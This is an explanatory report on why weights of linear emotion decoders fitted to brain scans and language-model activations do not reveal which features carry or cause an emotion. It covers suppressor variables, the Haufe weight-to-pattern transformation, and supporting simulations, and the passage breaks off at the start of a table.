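# Why decoder weights do not show which features cause an emotion

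## What do a decoder and an encoding model each say about an emotion?

An emotion decoder is a statistical model that predicts an emotion from many measurements at once. Neuroscientists fit decoders to brain scans. From the activity at thousands of points in a person's brain, a decoder estimates how frightened the person is, or whether the film they are watching is sad. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit decoders to the numbers the program computes while processing an emotional text.

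Many of these decoders are linear, which means they multiply each measurement by a fixed number, its weight, and add up the products. Researchers can map the weights by colouring each point of the brain according to its weight. A large weight does not show that a point helps produce the emotion, though readers easily take the bright points on the map that way. The measurement at that point may carry no information about the emotion, and even if it does, it may not be one of the emotion's causes.

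### Features and labels

A *feature* is one measured quantity that goes into a model. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the features are usually voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. The scanner records a signal from each voxel that depends on the oxygen level of the blood, which changes when nearby nerve cells become more active. A typical data set has about 100,000 voxels (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Each voxel is still a coarse unit, with about 5.5 million neurons by one estimate (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*). The scanner also picks up only the metabolic side of neural activity, averaged over many cells (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014, *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*).

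Researchers also have to turn a signal that changes from second to second into one value per feature. In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) showed five people 2,181 short silent videos. They shifted the recorded signal by four seconds, because the blood responds with a delay, and averaged it over each video to get one value per voxel. In *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2025) also averaged over space, merging 3-millimetre voxels into 273 regions, so each feature in their models is a whole region.

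A language model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer adds its contribution to a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes the list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and each position in the list is one feature. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) recorded the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short stories. They averaged the activations over all tokens from the fiftieth onward, by which point the story's emotion should be apparent. Unlike a voxel, such a feature has no measurement error, because the researcher reads the exact number that the program uses.

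The *label* is what the decoder has to predict, and studies of the same emotion can use quite different labels. For one of their decoders, Jiang and colleagues labeled film clips as negative or neutral, according to what each clip was meant to evoke. Horikawa and colleagues used average ratings on 34 emotion categories, such as joy and horror, from other people who had watched the videos in an earlier study. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character experiences that emotion, and used the emotion each story was supposed to express as the label.

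Saarimäki and colleagues asked 16 women to rate film scenes twice, once for the characters' emotions and once for their own, and then scanned 50 other women watching the same scenes. The two ratings rose and fell together for fear and sadness but often differed for guilt and anger. Raters mostly felt pity and nostalgia themselves without seeing much of either in the characters. A decoder of "anger" may therefore track the characters' anger or the viewers'. When the raters are not the people scanned, it tracks what a typical viewer feels, which may differ from what the person in the scanner felt. Timing also matters for any claim about causes. In a stimulus-based design, an experimenter chooses a film before the brain responds to it, whereas in a response-based design, a viewer rates her own feeling after the response.

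### Two directions of prediction

Write x for the list of features, x₁ to x_M, and s for the label. A linear decoder computes

ŝ = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

The hat on ŝ marks an estimate, and wᵀx is shorthand for the sum on the right. The numbers w₁ to w_M are the *weights*. Together they are also called a *filter*, because a good set of weights lets the emotion signal through and blocks everything else. If the label has only two values, such as frightening and neutral, the researcher adds a cut-off and labels estimates above it "frightening" and those below it "neutral".

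An *encoding model* runs the other way and predicts the features from the label:

x = a·s + noise

For the first feature, the equation is x₁ = a₁s + noise₁, and the other features follow the same form. The numbers a₁ to a_M form the *pattern*. Each number shows how strongly the emotion signal appears in its feature, and the sign shows whether the feature goes up or down with the emotion. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses "noise" to mean both measurement error and the activity of every brain process that the study is not about. The paper calls an encoding model a *forward* model because it follows the data from their source to the sensor, and a decoder a *backward* model because it is meant to reverse that process.

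The standard analysis of fMRI data, which tests each voxel separately for a difference between conditions, is an encoding model, as *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* notes. In this report, "feature" always means a measured quantity such as a voxel, although the encoding literature usually uses the word for a property of the stimulus, such as the amount of motion in a film. The review *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* describes encoding and decoding as complementary and adds that researchers often confuse them.

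### A small example

Suppose a person watches two frightening and two neutral clips while a scanner records activity in two voxels, A and B. The label is +1 for a frightening clip and −1 for a neutral one. The table shows each voxel's activity as a deviation from its own average.

| Clip | Label s | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening 1 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| Frightening 2 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
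| Neutral 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

The *variance* of a voxel measures how much its response varies, and is the average of its squared deviations. It is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8 for A, 2.5 for B, and 1 for the label. The *covariance* of two quantities measures how much they vary together, and is the average product of their deviations across the clips. The covariance with the label is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2 for A and 1.5 for B. The *correlation* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so it always lies between −1 and 1. The correlation with the label is 0.71 for A and 0.95 for B, so A's response changes by a larger amount with fear, but B's response is more consistently related to it.

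The voxels also covary with each other, here with a value of 4. Collecting all these numbers for the features gives the *covariance matrix*, written Σ, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

| Σ | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel A | 8 | 4 |
| Voxel B | 4 | 2.5 |

For 100,000 voxels the same table has ten billion entries.

We fit both models by minimizing the squared errors. In the encoding model, each voxel's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. The pattern is 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so both voxels go up with fear. The best decoder weights are −0.25 for A and 1 for B. With the values in the table, the first clip gives −0.25 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 1, the second gives 0 + 1 = 1, and the neutral clips give −1 each. The decoder predicts every label exactly, even though it gives a negative weight to A, which rises during frightening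 clips.

Both lists are correct, and both have one number per voxel. An entry in the pattern depends only on that voxel and the label, so A's entry is still 2 if voxel B is removed from the data. A decoder weight also depends on the other voxels in the decoder. Without B, the best weight for A is +0.25. It becomes negative only when B is included, because the decoder then uses A to correct B. A feature that carries no emotion signal and gets its weight only from such corrections is called a *suppressor*. Pattern entries and weights also have different units. If the scanner software multiplied all of A's readings by ten, A's pattern entry would grow tenfold and its weight would shrink to a tenth, though nothing about the brain had changed.

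### Prediction, expression and cause

Three questions about an emotion and a set of features are easy to confuse: whether we can predict the emotion from the features, which features express it, and which features cause it.

A decoder is built to predict, and it is judged by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Jiang and colleagues trained a decoder on scans of 59 people, and it distinguished negative from neutral clips with 94 percent accuracy when tested each time on a person left out of the training. Horikawa and colleagues decoded each brain region separately and could predict 31 of their 34 emotion categories from at least one region in all five viewers. The exceptions were envy, contempt and guilt. Such results show only that brain activity contains information that distinguishes the alternatives included in the study. Varoquaux and Thirion give the example of a decoder that separates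 pictures of faces from pictures of houses, which does not show how the brain recognises letters. Similarly, a decoder that separates negative from neutral clips does not show whether the activity reflects fear, disgust or simply alertness.

An encoding model shows how an emotion is expressed in brain activity. Varoquaux and Thirion say that encoding shows which regions a task *recruits*, whereas decoding shows what an observer can infer about the task from the activity. Horikawa and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the same recordings. Each voxel had its own encoding model, which took all 34 emotion ratings as inputs instead of a single s. A pattern of activity alone cannot separate an emotion from whatever regularly accompanies it, and frightening videos also differ from calm ones in what they show. Horikawa and colleagues therefore compared these encoding models with others built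 from the objects and the meaning of the scenes. The emotion ratings predicted activity better in several regions, including parts of the frontal cortex.

Showing that a feature causes an emotion requires a different kind of evidence, ideally from changing the feature and observing whether the emotion changes. Experimenters can seldom do this precisely in a human brain, but they can in a language model, and some papers separate the question of cause from the question of decoding. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports decoders that reliably tell emotions apart from residual-stream activations, but treats as an open empirical question whether pushing the activations in the decoder's direction would change the emotion of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues first found that activity along their "blissful" direction correlated at 0.71 with how strongly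 the model preferred an activity to others. That correlation could arise even if the direction accompanied the preference without causing it. They then added the direction to the activations, and the preference scores of the activities in question rose. This second experiment is evidence about cause, specifically about what affects the model's choices between activities.

Haufe and colleagues describe two users of brain data. An engineer building a brain-computer interface, a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through their brain activity, needs accurate predictions, whichever electrodes supply them. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue without destroying a function must know where that function arises, so a model that suits the engineer may be useless to the surgeon. The paper's own remedy does not fully solve the surgeon's problem, because it recovers the places where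 a signal is *reflected*, and a region can reflect a function without being necessary for it. The decision to cut therefore depends on which regions cause the function.

People often take large decoder weights to show where the brain generates an emotion. Haufe and colleagues call it a "widespread misconception" that places with large weights must be strongly related to the condition under study, and the claim that those places generate the emotion is stronger still. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a map of weights might cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

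## Why does a decoder give weight to features that carry no emotion signal?

Two features are enough to produce a misleading weight. Suppose a researcher places two electrodes on a person's scalp and records electrical activity while the person watches frightening and neutral clips. The first electrode picks up a fear signal, s, but also the electrical activity of the heart, d, which is much stronger. The second electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

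x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The heartbeat is a *distractor*, which means variation in the features that is unrelated to the emotion. Subtracting the second electrode from the first removes the heartbeat, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The best decoder therefore has the weights 1 and −1. On a map of the weights, both electrodes look equally important, although the second one records nothing about fear.

Suppose the first electrode records s plus the heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat, where s is +1 for frightening clips and −1 for neutral ones, and the heartbeat has a variance of 9. The first electrode then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32 with the label, the second has a correlation of 0, and the difference between them has a correlation of 1. If the first electrode reads 3, the clip could be frightening (1 + 2) or neutral (−1 + 4). The second electrode carries no information about the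 clip on its own, but here it distinguishes the two cases because it reads 2 if the clip is frightening and 4 if it is neutral.

Haufe and colleagues use this case, with an unspecified signal in place of fear, and conclude that two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the features contains the signal. The weights do not even show which one is more likely to. If the second electrode picked up the heartbeat at a tenth of the strength, the best decoder would have to multiply it by −10, and the electrode without any fear signal would dominate the map. (The example assumes that the heartbeat is unrelated to fear. Real fear can quicken the heart, and the second electrode would then carry some information after all.)

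The features can also be moments rather than places. Another of the paper's examples uses one moment before a stimulus and one after it. A decoder of the response to a film clip may subtract the activity just before the clip from the activity during it to remove slow drifts. It then gives a large weight to activity recorded before the viewer sees the clip.

### A larger weight on the feature without signal

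In the heartbeat example the two weights are equal in size and the uninformative feature has the negative one. Neither is a general rule, as a second example from Haufe and colleagues shows. Retold for fear, it has two features whose averages are (1.5, 0) for frightening clips and (−1.5, 0) for neutral ones. Only x₁ differs between the two kinds of clip. Around these averages both features vary from clip to clip, in the same way for both classes:

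| Σ within each class | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

If this variation follows a normal distribution, linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of fitting a decoder to two classes, gives the best possible weights:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two lists of averages, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ (multiplying by Σ⁻¹ undoes multiplying by Σ), and ∝ means "proportional to". Only the proportions of the weights matter, because doubling every weight and the cut-off leaves every decision unchanged. The covariance of all clips together would give the same proportions as the covariance within each class.

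The difference of the averages is (3, 0). To invert a two-by-two matrix, we swap the two variances, change the sign of the covariances and divide everything by 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. The division affects both weights equally, so we can leave it out:

w₁ ∝ 0.15 × 3 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.45

w₂ ∝ 0.30 × 3 + 1.02 × 0 = 0.90

The decoder gives a positive weight to the feature that does not differ between frightening and neutral clips, and this weight is twice as large as that of the feature that does differ.

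The decoder gives weight to x₂ because x₁ and x₂ have a covariance of −0.30. When x₂ is one unit above its average, x₁ tends to be 0.30/0.15 = 2 units too low, for reasons unrelated to fear. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ corrects for this. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 1.02 − 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42, while the averages stay at 1.5 and −1.5.

| Decoder | Noise variance | Correlation with the label |
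|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| x₂ alone | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The first correlation is 1.5/√(1.5² + 1.02) and the last is 1.5/√(1.5² + 0.42). The true correlation for x₂ is zero, and the 0.04 that Haufe and colleagues report arose by chance in their simulated sample. When the correlation rises from 0.83 to 0.92, the share of clips misclassified with a cut-off at zero drops from about 7 percent to about 1 percent. A researcher who removed x₂ as irrelevant would therefore have a worse decoder.

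### Amplifying the signal and avoiding the noise

A filter has to let the emotion signal through and block everything else, and these two purposes usually call for different weights. In the example, the weights (1, 0) would let the signal through, since it is all in x₁. The noise varies mostly along the direction (1, −0.31), so weights at right angles to it, in the proportion 1 to 3.2, would block most of it. The best weights, in the proportion 1 to 2, are a compromise between the two. Haufe and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a weight alone how much of it serves each purpose.

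Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case for two features of which only the first carries the signal. With c for the correlation between the features' noise, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of that noise, the best weights satisfy

w₂/w₁ = −c · σ₁/σ₂

For the numbers above, c is −0.77 and σ₁/σ₂ is 2.6, which gives 2 again. The second feature gets no weight only if its noise is uncorrelated with the first feature's noise. It gets a large weight if the correlation is strong, or if its readings vary little and the decoder has to scale them up.

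Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that nearby voxels in fMRI have highly correlated noise. In their example, a voxel that contains no information gets a substantial negative weight. The sign of the weight depends on how the noise enters the two features. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study that predicts behaviour from the connections between brain regions, gives an imaginary example where the weight is positive. One connection equals the behaviour minus noise and the other equals the noise, so the best decoder adds them with a weight of 1 each, which cancels the noise.

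### Signals with no weight or the wrong sign

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because its weight is small. Suppose a researcher has rescaled two features and the label to a variance of 1. Write r₁ and r₂ for the features' correlations with the label and r₁₂ for the correlation between them. The least-squares weight of the second feature is

w₂ = (r₂ − r₁ · r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)

If the second feature were only a noisy copy of the first, its correlation with the label would be r₁ · r₁₂. Its weight depends on how much its actual correlation, r₂, differs from that product. *When do suppressor effects occur*, a regression tutorial from Statistical Horizons, uses the values r₁ = 0.40, r₂ = 0.20 and r₁₂ = 0.60. A noisy copy would have a correlation of 0.24 with the label. Because r₂ is lower, the second weight is negative, at −0.06, and the first rises from 0.40 to 0.44. If r₂ were exactly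 0.24, the second weight would be zero, even though the feature would still correlate positively with the label.

All three correlations in this example are positive, so checking them one by one gives no obvious warning of the negative weight. The tutorial's author at first believed that the effect required correlations with inconsistent signs. For an emotion decoder, the equivalent mistake would be to see a region's negative weight and report that the region becomes less active during fear. Voxel A in the earlier example of four clips also had a negative weight, but it was more active during the frightening clips.

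An informative voxel can also get little or no weight because of how researchers fit the decoder. With 100,000 voxels and far fewer scans, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights. If two voxels both record exactly s, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all decode equally well. A penalty on the squared weights favours the even split, and with a hundred such voxels each would get only 1/100. The lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, is popular because it sets most weights to exactly zero, so the map is easier to read. But that sum is 1 for all three solutions, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a fitting procedure may select one of two about equally informative voxels and drop the other. A map with a few isolated bright points is thus compatible with an emotion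 signal spread across much of the brain.

### Suppressors in psychological testing

The term "suppressor" comes from the psychologist Paul Horst, who noticed in 1941, decades before anyone decoded brain scans, that variables uncorrelated with an outcome can improve its prediction. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), these variables are called suppressors because they suppress variation in other predictors that is irrelevant to the outcome. Kim (2019) finds the same idea in a 1939 paper by Mendershausen, which used the name "clearing variate".

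Horst's own example was the selection of pilots. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with skill at navigation, but it was correlated with the candidates' scores for technical ability, which did predict navigation. Adding verbal ability with a negative weight improved the prediction considerably. Presumably the technical tests partly measured reading, so subtracting the verbal score gave a purer measure of technical ability. The negative weight does not mean that good readers make bad navigators. Verbal ability has the same role as the second electrode in the heartbeat example.

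A variable that is positively correlated with the outcome can also act as a suppressor, a possibility Lubin considered in 1957. Psychologists call it a negative suppressor if it still gets a negative weight, as in the example with the correlations of 0.40 and 0.20.

Kim also noticed that two fields give opposite advice about variables with the same structure. Textbooks on testing call them suppressors and recommend including them in a regression. Researchers who study cause and effect call them *instruments*, meaning variables linked to an outcome only through the supposed cause, and recommend leaving them out of an ordinary regression, where they can increase the bias from hidden common causes. Kim attributes the disagreement to different goals, since testing researchers want to predict an outcome and causal researchers want to explain it.

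### How often does it happen in real recordings?

The examples so far show that features without signal can get high weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the published demonstrations were special cases with a weak signal, and tested how often this happens when the signal is stronger.

The researchers started with a five-minute recording of one epilepsy patient resting with closed eyes. The patient had 64 electrodes implanted in the head, 38 of which gave usable data. The recording contained real brain noise but no response to any stimulus, so the researchers could add a signal and know exactly where it was. They cut the recording into 60 trials of an imaginary condition A and 56 of an imaginary condition B, then added a smooth bump, about a second long, to the A trials on between 2 and all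 38 of the usable electrodes. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the height of the bump relative to the fluctuations in the average B trial, ranged from 1 to 8.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two decoders for each combination: a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the two classes, and a version of multiple kernel learning that groups the features by electrode and can drop whole electrodes. They ranked the electrodes by their contribution to each decoder. Electrodes without a signal ranked too high only when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and they seldom reached the top 10, especially when the signal was strong and present on many electrodes. The multiple kernel learning decoder made fewer such errors. The support vector machine's weights also resembled the added signal fairly well, with an average similarity of 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 for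 whole electrodes, where 1 is a perfect match. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can, in some cases, be trusted to show where two conditions differ.

How far this applies to other data depends first on sparsity, the share of features that contain the signal. If 30 of 38 electrodes carry it, only eight others could wrongly enter the top 10, compared with 36 if only two carry it. The researchers note that in real recordings of this kind, often only a few electrodes carry the signal. In 16 data sets, typically 2 to 20 percent of the electrodes responded selectively to faces. The most reassuring results thus come from the less typical situation, in which most electrodes carry the signal.

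A stronger signal does not necessarily make the weights easier to interpret. The formula of Wilming and colleagues does not include the size of the signal, so for the best possible decoder, a stronger fear signal would not change the ratio of the two weights. The improvement in the simulations probably comes from the way a support vector machine limits the size of its weights, because once the signal is strong enough to separate the trials, cancelling noise brings little further benefit. Cancellation helps more when the emotional difference is subtle. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary how strongly the noise was correlated between electrodes, although this correlation creates suppressors. They expect more spatial smoothness in fMRI, and they admit that it is not easy to tell which of their simulated cases a given data set resembles.

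*Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence from actual fMRI scans. Seventeen people looked at blocks of faces and scenes, and also rested in the scanner without any pictures. The researchers used one run with pictures to sort the voxels in a part of the visual system into those that responded more to faces and those that responded more to scenes. From the resting scans, they calculated how strongly each voxel's activity correlated with that of the voxels with the opposite preference. They treated this correlation as noise because no pictures were shown during rest. They then trained a decoder on another run.

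Voxels with above-median noise correlations got higher weights than the rest, as the theory of suppressors predicts. The difference was consistent across people, but the relationship was very weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.045 between a voxel's noise correlation and its weight. Even some of that may be because the voxels with high noise correlations also distinguished faces from scenes slightly better. Bejjanki and colleagues therefore simulated voxels whose preferences stayed fixed while the noise correlation between the two groups rose from 0 to 0.22, the range of positive values in their scans. Decoding accuracy rose steadily with it, so the decoder was using the shared noise. Although the average relationship in the real scans was weak, individual voxels could still have large errors, and a reader looking for the bright spots on a map sees those errors.

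## How are weights turned into a pattern, and what does the pattern show?

To find where the emotion signal appears, a researcher can convert a trained decoder into an encoding model. Haufe and colleagues developed this conversion, which later papers call the *Haufe transformation*. It treats the decoder's output as a known quantity, like a label, and measures how strongly that output appears in each feature.

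### The formula and its proof

Suppose a decoder estimates several signals at once, for example fear and sadness. Its weights form a table W with one column per signal, and its outputs form a list, ŝ = Wᵀx. As before, x is the list of features, and every quantity is a deviation from its own average. We are looking for an encoding model

x = Aŝ + ε

in which each column of A is the pattern of one signal and ε is the residual, the part of the features that the outputs do not account for. The solution is

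A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, earlier written simply Σ, and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

The proof needs one assumption, which is that the residual is uncorrelated with the outputs. Writing E for the average over all measurements, we multiply both sides of the encoding model by ŝᵀ and take averages:

E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ]

The last term is zero by assumption, and E[ŝŝᵀ] is Σŝ. On the left, ŝᵀ is the same as xᵀW, so E[xŝᵀ] = E[xxᵀ]W = ΣₓW. This leaves ΣₓW = AΣŝ, and multiplying by the inverse of Σŝ gives the formula. (The inverse exists as long as no output is a weighted sum of the others.)

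Every linear decoder satisfies this assumption, so it is not a claim about the brain. If we compute A from the formula and define the residual ε as x − Aŝ, ε is automatically uncorrelated with the outputs, because Aŝ contains all the variation in x that goes along with them. The formula therefore gives a pattern for any linear decoder, including a useless one.

For a single decoded signal, the pattern entry of feature j is

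aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

This is the covariance of the feature with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. It is also the slope of the line that best predicts the feature from the output. Haufe and colleagues show that fitting such lines by least squares, which Parra and colleagues proposed in 2005, gives the same pattern.

The single-signal version also does not require the full covariance matrix, only the covariance between each voxel and the output. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* calculated the covariance between each brain connection and the predicted score in the training data, then averaged the results over 40 splits of the data.

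### What happens to the suppressors

In the earlier example with two correlated features, only x₁ differed between frightening and neutral clips, but the best weights were 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The transformation uses the covariance across all clips, so the variance of x₁ also includes the difference between the two kinds of clip. This adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the 1.02 within each class:

| Σₓ | x₁ | x₂ |
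|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.27 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The covariances with the output ŝ = x₁ + 2x₂ are

Cov(x₁, ŝ) = 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

Cov(x₂, ŝ) = −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the output is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). The suppressor has a pattern value of 0 even though it had the larger weight. Adding 2x₂ removes the noise that the two features share, so the sum is uncorrelated with x₂.

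The transformation also gives the right answer in the other two examples:

| Example | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Two electrodes, the second recording only the heartbeat | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Two features with correlated noise | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Voxels A and B during four clips | −0.25 and 1 | 2 and 1.5 |

Voxel A's entry is now positive, and both voxels' entries match the encoding model that we fitted directly to the labels.

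Doubling all the weights halves every pattern entry, so only the proportions within a pattern matter. If the features are uncorrelated, each pattern entry is proportional to the feature's weight times its variance. If the variances are also equal, a researcher could interpret the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues note that the features in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

### A simulation with 64 channels

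To test the transformation on data more like a real recording, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in two patches with opposite signs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped with the signal only in the upper left. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, the distractor 60 percent and random noise 30 percent. The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each, and the noise was correlated between channels differently in each set.

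They then trained three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear decoder for two classes. One had no penalty on the weights, one had an L1 penalty (on the absolute weights, as in the lasso) and one had an L2 penalty (on the squared weights). They compared each map with the true signal pattern, and did the same for two maps made without a decoder, by relating each channel to the label separately.

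| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns from all three decoders | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The three sets of weights looked quite different, yet the patterns calculated from them were nearly the same. All three decoders also had large, mostly negative weights in the upper right corner, where there was only the distractor. These weights hardly changed from one data set to the next because the distractor was the same in each, so the weights needed to cancel it were the same too. Haufe and colleagues note that a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. Finding large weights in the same place when a study is repeated is therefore no evidence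 that the signal is there.

The conditions suited the transformation. The data followed a linear model, and a distractor with six times the signal's share made cancellation especially useful. There were also about 16 measurements per channel, whereas an fMRI study usually has far more voxels than scans.

### Checking patterns against the physics of EEG

In a real recording nobody knows the true pattern, but electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, allows a different check. Current from a small source in the brain spreads through the head and produces a smooth field at the electrodes, which physicists can calculate for any source location. If a signal comes from one place, its pattern should look like one of these calculated fields, but the decoder's weights need not.

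Haufe and colleagues used five minutes of EEG, recorded with 59 electrodes, from a person sitting with closed eyes in a parked car. Without using labels, they looked for weighted sums of the electrode signals with a strong alpha rhythm, an oscillation of 8 to 13 cycles per second, and kept the five best. For each of the five, they searched for the single brain source whose field came closest to the pattern. They then repeated the search with the weights, which they describe as conceptually wrong and did only as a demonstration.

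The fields of single sources had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. Two of the sources found from the patterns lay in central areas, where earlier research had located motor rhythms, and three lay towards the back of the head, where it had located visual rhythms. The weights were largest over central electrodes for all five signals, so someone reading them as a map would have put the three visual rhythms in the wrong place. Multiplying a map by the covariance of EEG data tends to make it smoother, which probably explains part of the improvement, but a smooth map does not necessarily fit a single source.

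The paper's fMRI example shows a smaller difference between weights and patterns. The researchers recorded nerve-cell activity and fMRI at the same time in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. Both the weights and the pattern peaked at about five seconds, the known delay of the blood response, so the weights gave the right timing. The pattern was less noisy than the weights and also showed the later dip in the response at about 15 seconds.

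### Why sparse weights do not give a sparse pattern

A lasso decoder can give zero weight to voxels that carry the emotion signal, but the transformation includes them in the pattern. If two voxels both record exactly the emotion signal s and the decoder's weights are (1, 0), its output is s. Both voxels have the same covariance with s, so the pattern is (1, 1).

The pattern can also have fewer nonzero entries than the weights, as in the example with the weights (1, 2), where it has only one. A penalty on the weights limits how many features the decoder uses, but the number of features in which the signal appears also depends on the covariance matrix.

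Penalties on the decoder's weights are still useful because, with little data, a decoder without one fits the noise and predicts poorly. Haufe and colleagues point out that the quality of the pattern depends on how well the decoder recovers the signal, regardless of how its weights look. A researcher with good reason to believe that only a few regions carry the signal should instead penalize the pattern, by fitting the encoding model x = aŝ + ε with a lasso penalty on a. In the simulation, this made the patterns slightly sparser without a significant change in accuracy.

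### Does the decoder add anything to the map?

In the simulation, the covariance of each channel with the label matched the true pattern as well as the transformed weights did, and it required no decoder. This was no coincidence. The weights of a least-squares decoder are w = Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, s), and multiplying them by Σₓ cancels the inverse:

Σₓw = Σₓ Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, s) = Cov(x, s)

Each feature's value in the pattern is proportional to its covariance with the label, which researchers calculated long before they used decoders. For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the average activity in the two classes. Training the decoder adjusts the weights for correlations between features, and turning the weights into a pattern undoes that adjustment.

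Haufe and colleagues derive this result themselves and accept that the pattern of such a decoder is therefore no easier to interpret than the feature-by-feature analysis, although the decoder predicts the label better. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)*, which describes a software package for decoding EEG, also states that the transformed map is equivalent to the simple difference between the classes. It recommends the transformation mainly as a direct link between the map and the decoder and as a check on the data.

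The equivalence also holds for any decoder that reproduces its training labels exactly, which is easy with 100,000 voxels and a few hundred scans. The decoder's output on those scans is the label, so a pattern calculated from them is again each voxel's covariance with the label. The objection is therefore right for all these decoders, and a researcher who wants to know which voxels differ in average activity between fear and calm doesn't need the decoder. The decoder adds its accuracy on new data, which shows how much all the voxels together reveal about the emotion.

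### When the two maps differ

The two maps can differ if the decoder has a penalty on its weights, if researchers fit it by something other than squared errors (as with logistic regression and support vector machines), or if there is no label at all, as in the EEG recording. The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ. With I for the identity matrix, its pattern is

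a ∝ Σₓ(Σₓ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, s)

With no penalty (λ = 0), the pattern is each feature's covariance with the label, Cov(x, s). As λ grows, the pattern approaches Σₓ Cov(x, s), which is the same map smoothed by the covariance matrix Σₓ. The smoothing gives features that vary together more similar entries, whether or not they all carry the signal.

This smoothing can make a suppressor reappear in the pattern. In the example with two features, a very strong penalty changes the weights from the proportion (1, 2) to (1, 0). The decoder's output is then x₁, including the noise that x₁ shares with x₂. The features' covariances with the output are 3.27 and −0.30, and the pattern is (1, −0.09). The second entry looks small partly because x₂ varies little, and the correlation between x₂ and the output is −0.43. A reader of the transformed map would conclude that x₂ decreases with fear, although x₂ is unrelated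 to fear. The simpler analysis avoids this error because the covariance of x₂ with the label is still zero.

The transformed map correctly represents the decoder's output in both cases. But the output resembles the emotion only as far as the decoder is accurate, and any noise left in the output also appears in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a decoder's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

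Smoothing may also have a benefit. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, used scans of 5,260 children to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from the connections between brain regions. They repeatedly split the children into two halves, fitted a decoder to each half and compared the maps. The table shows how closely the maps agreed for kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression. A value of 1 means the maps were identical.

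| Measures predicted | Patterns | Feature by feature | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
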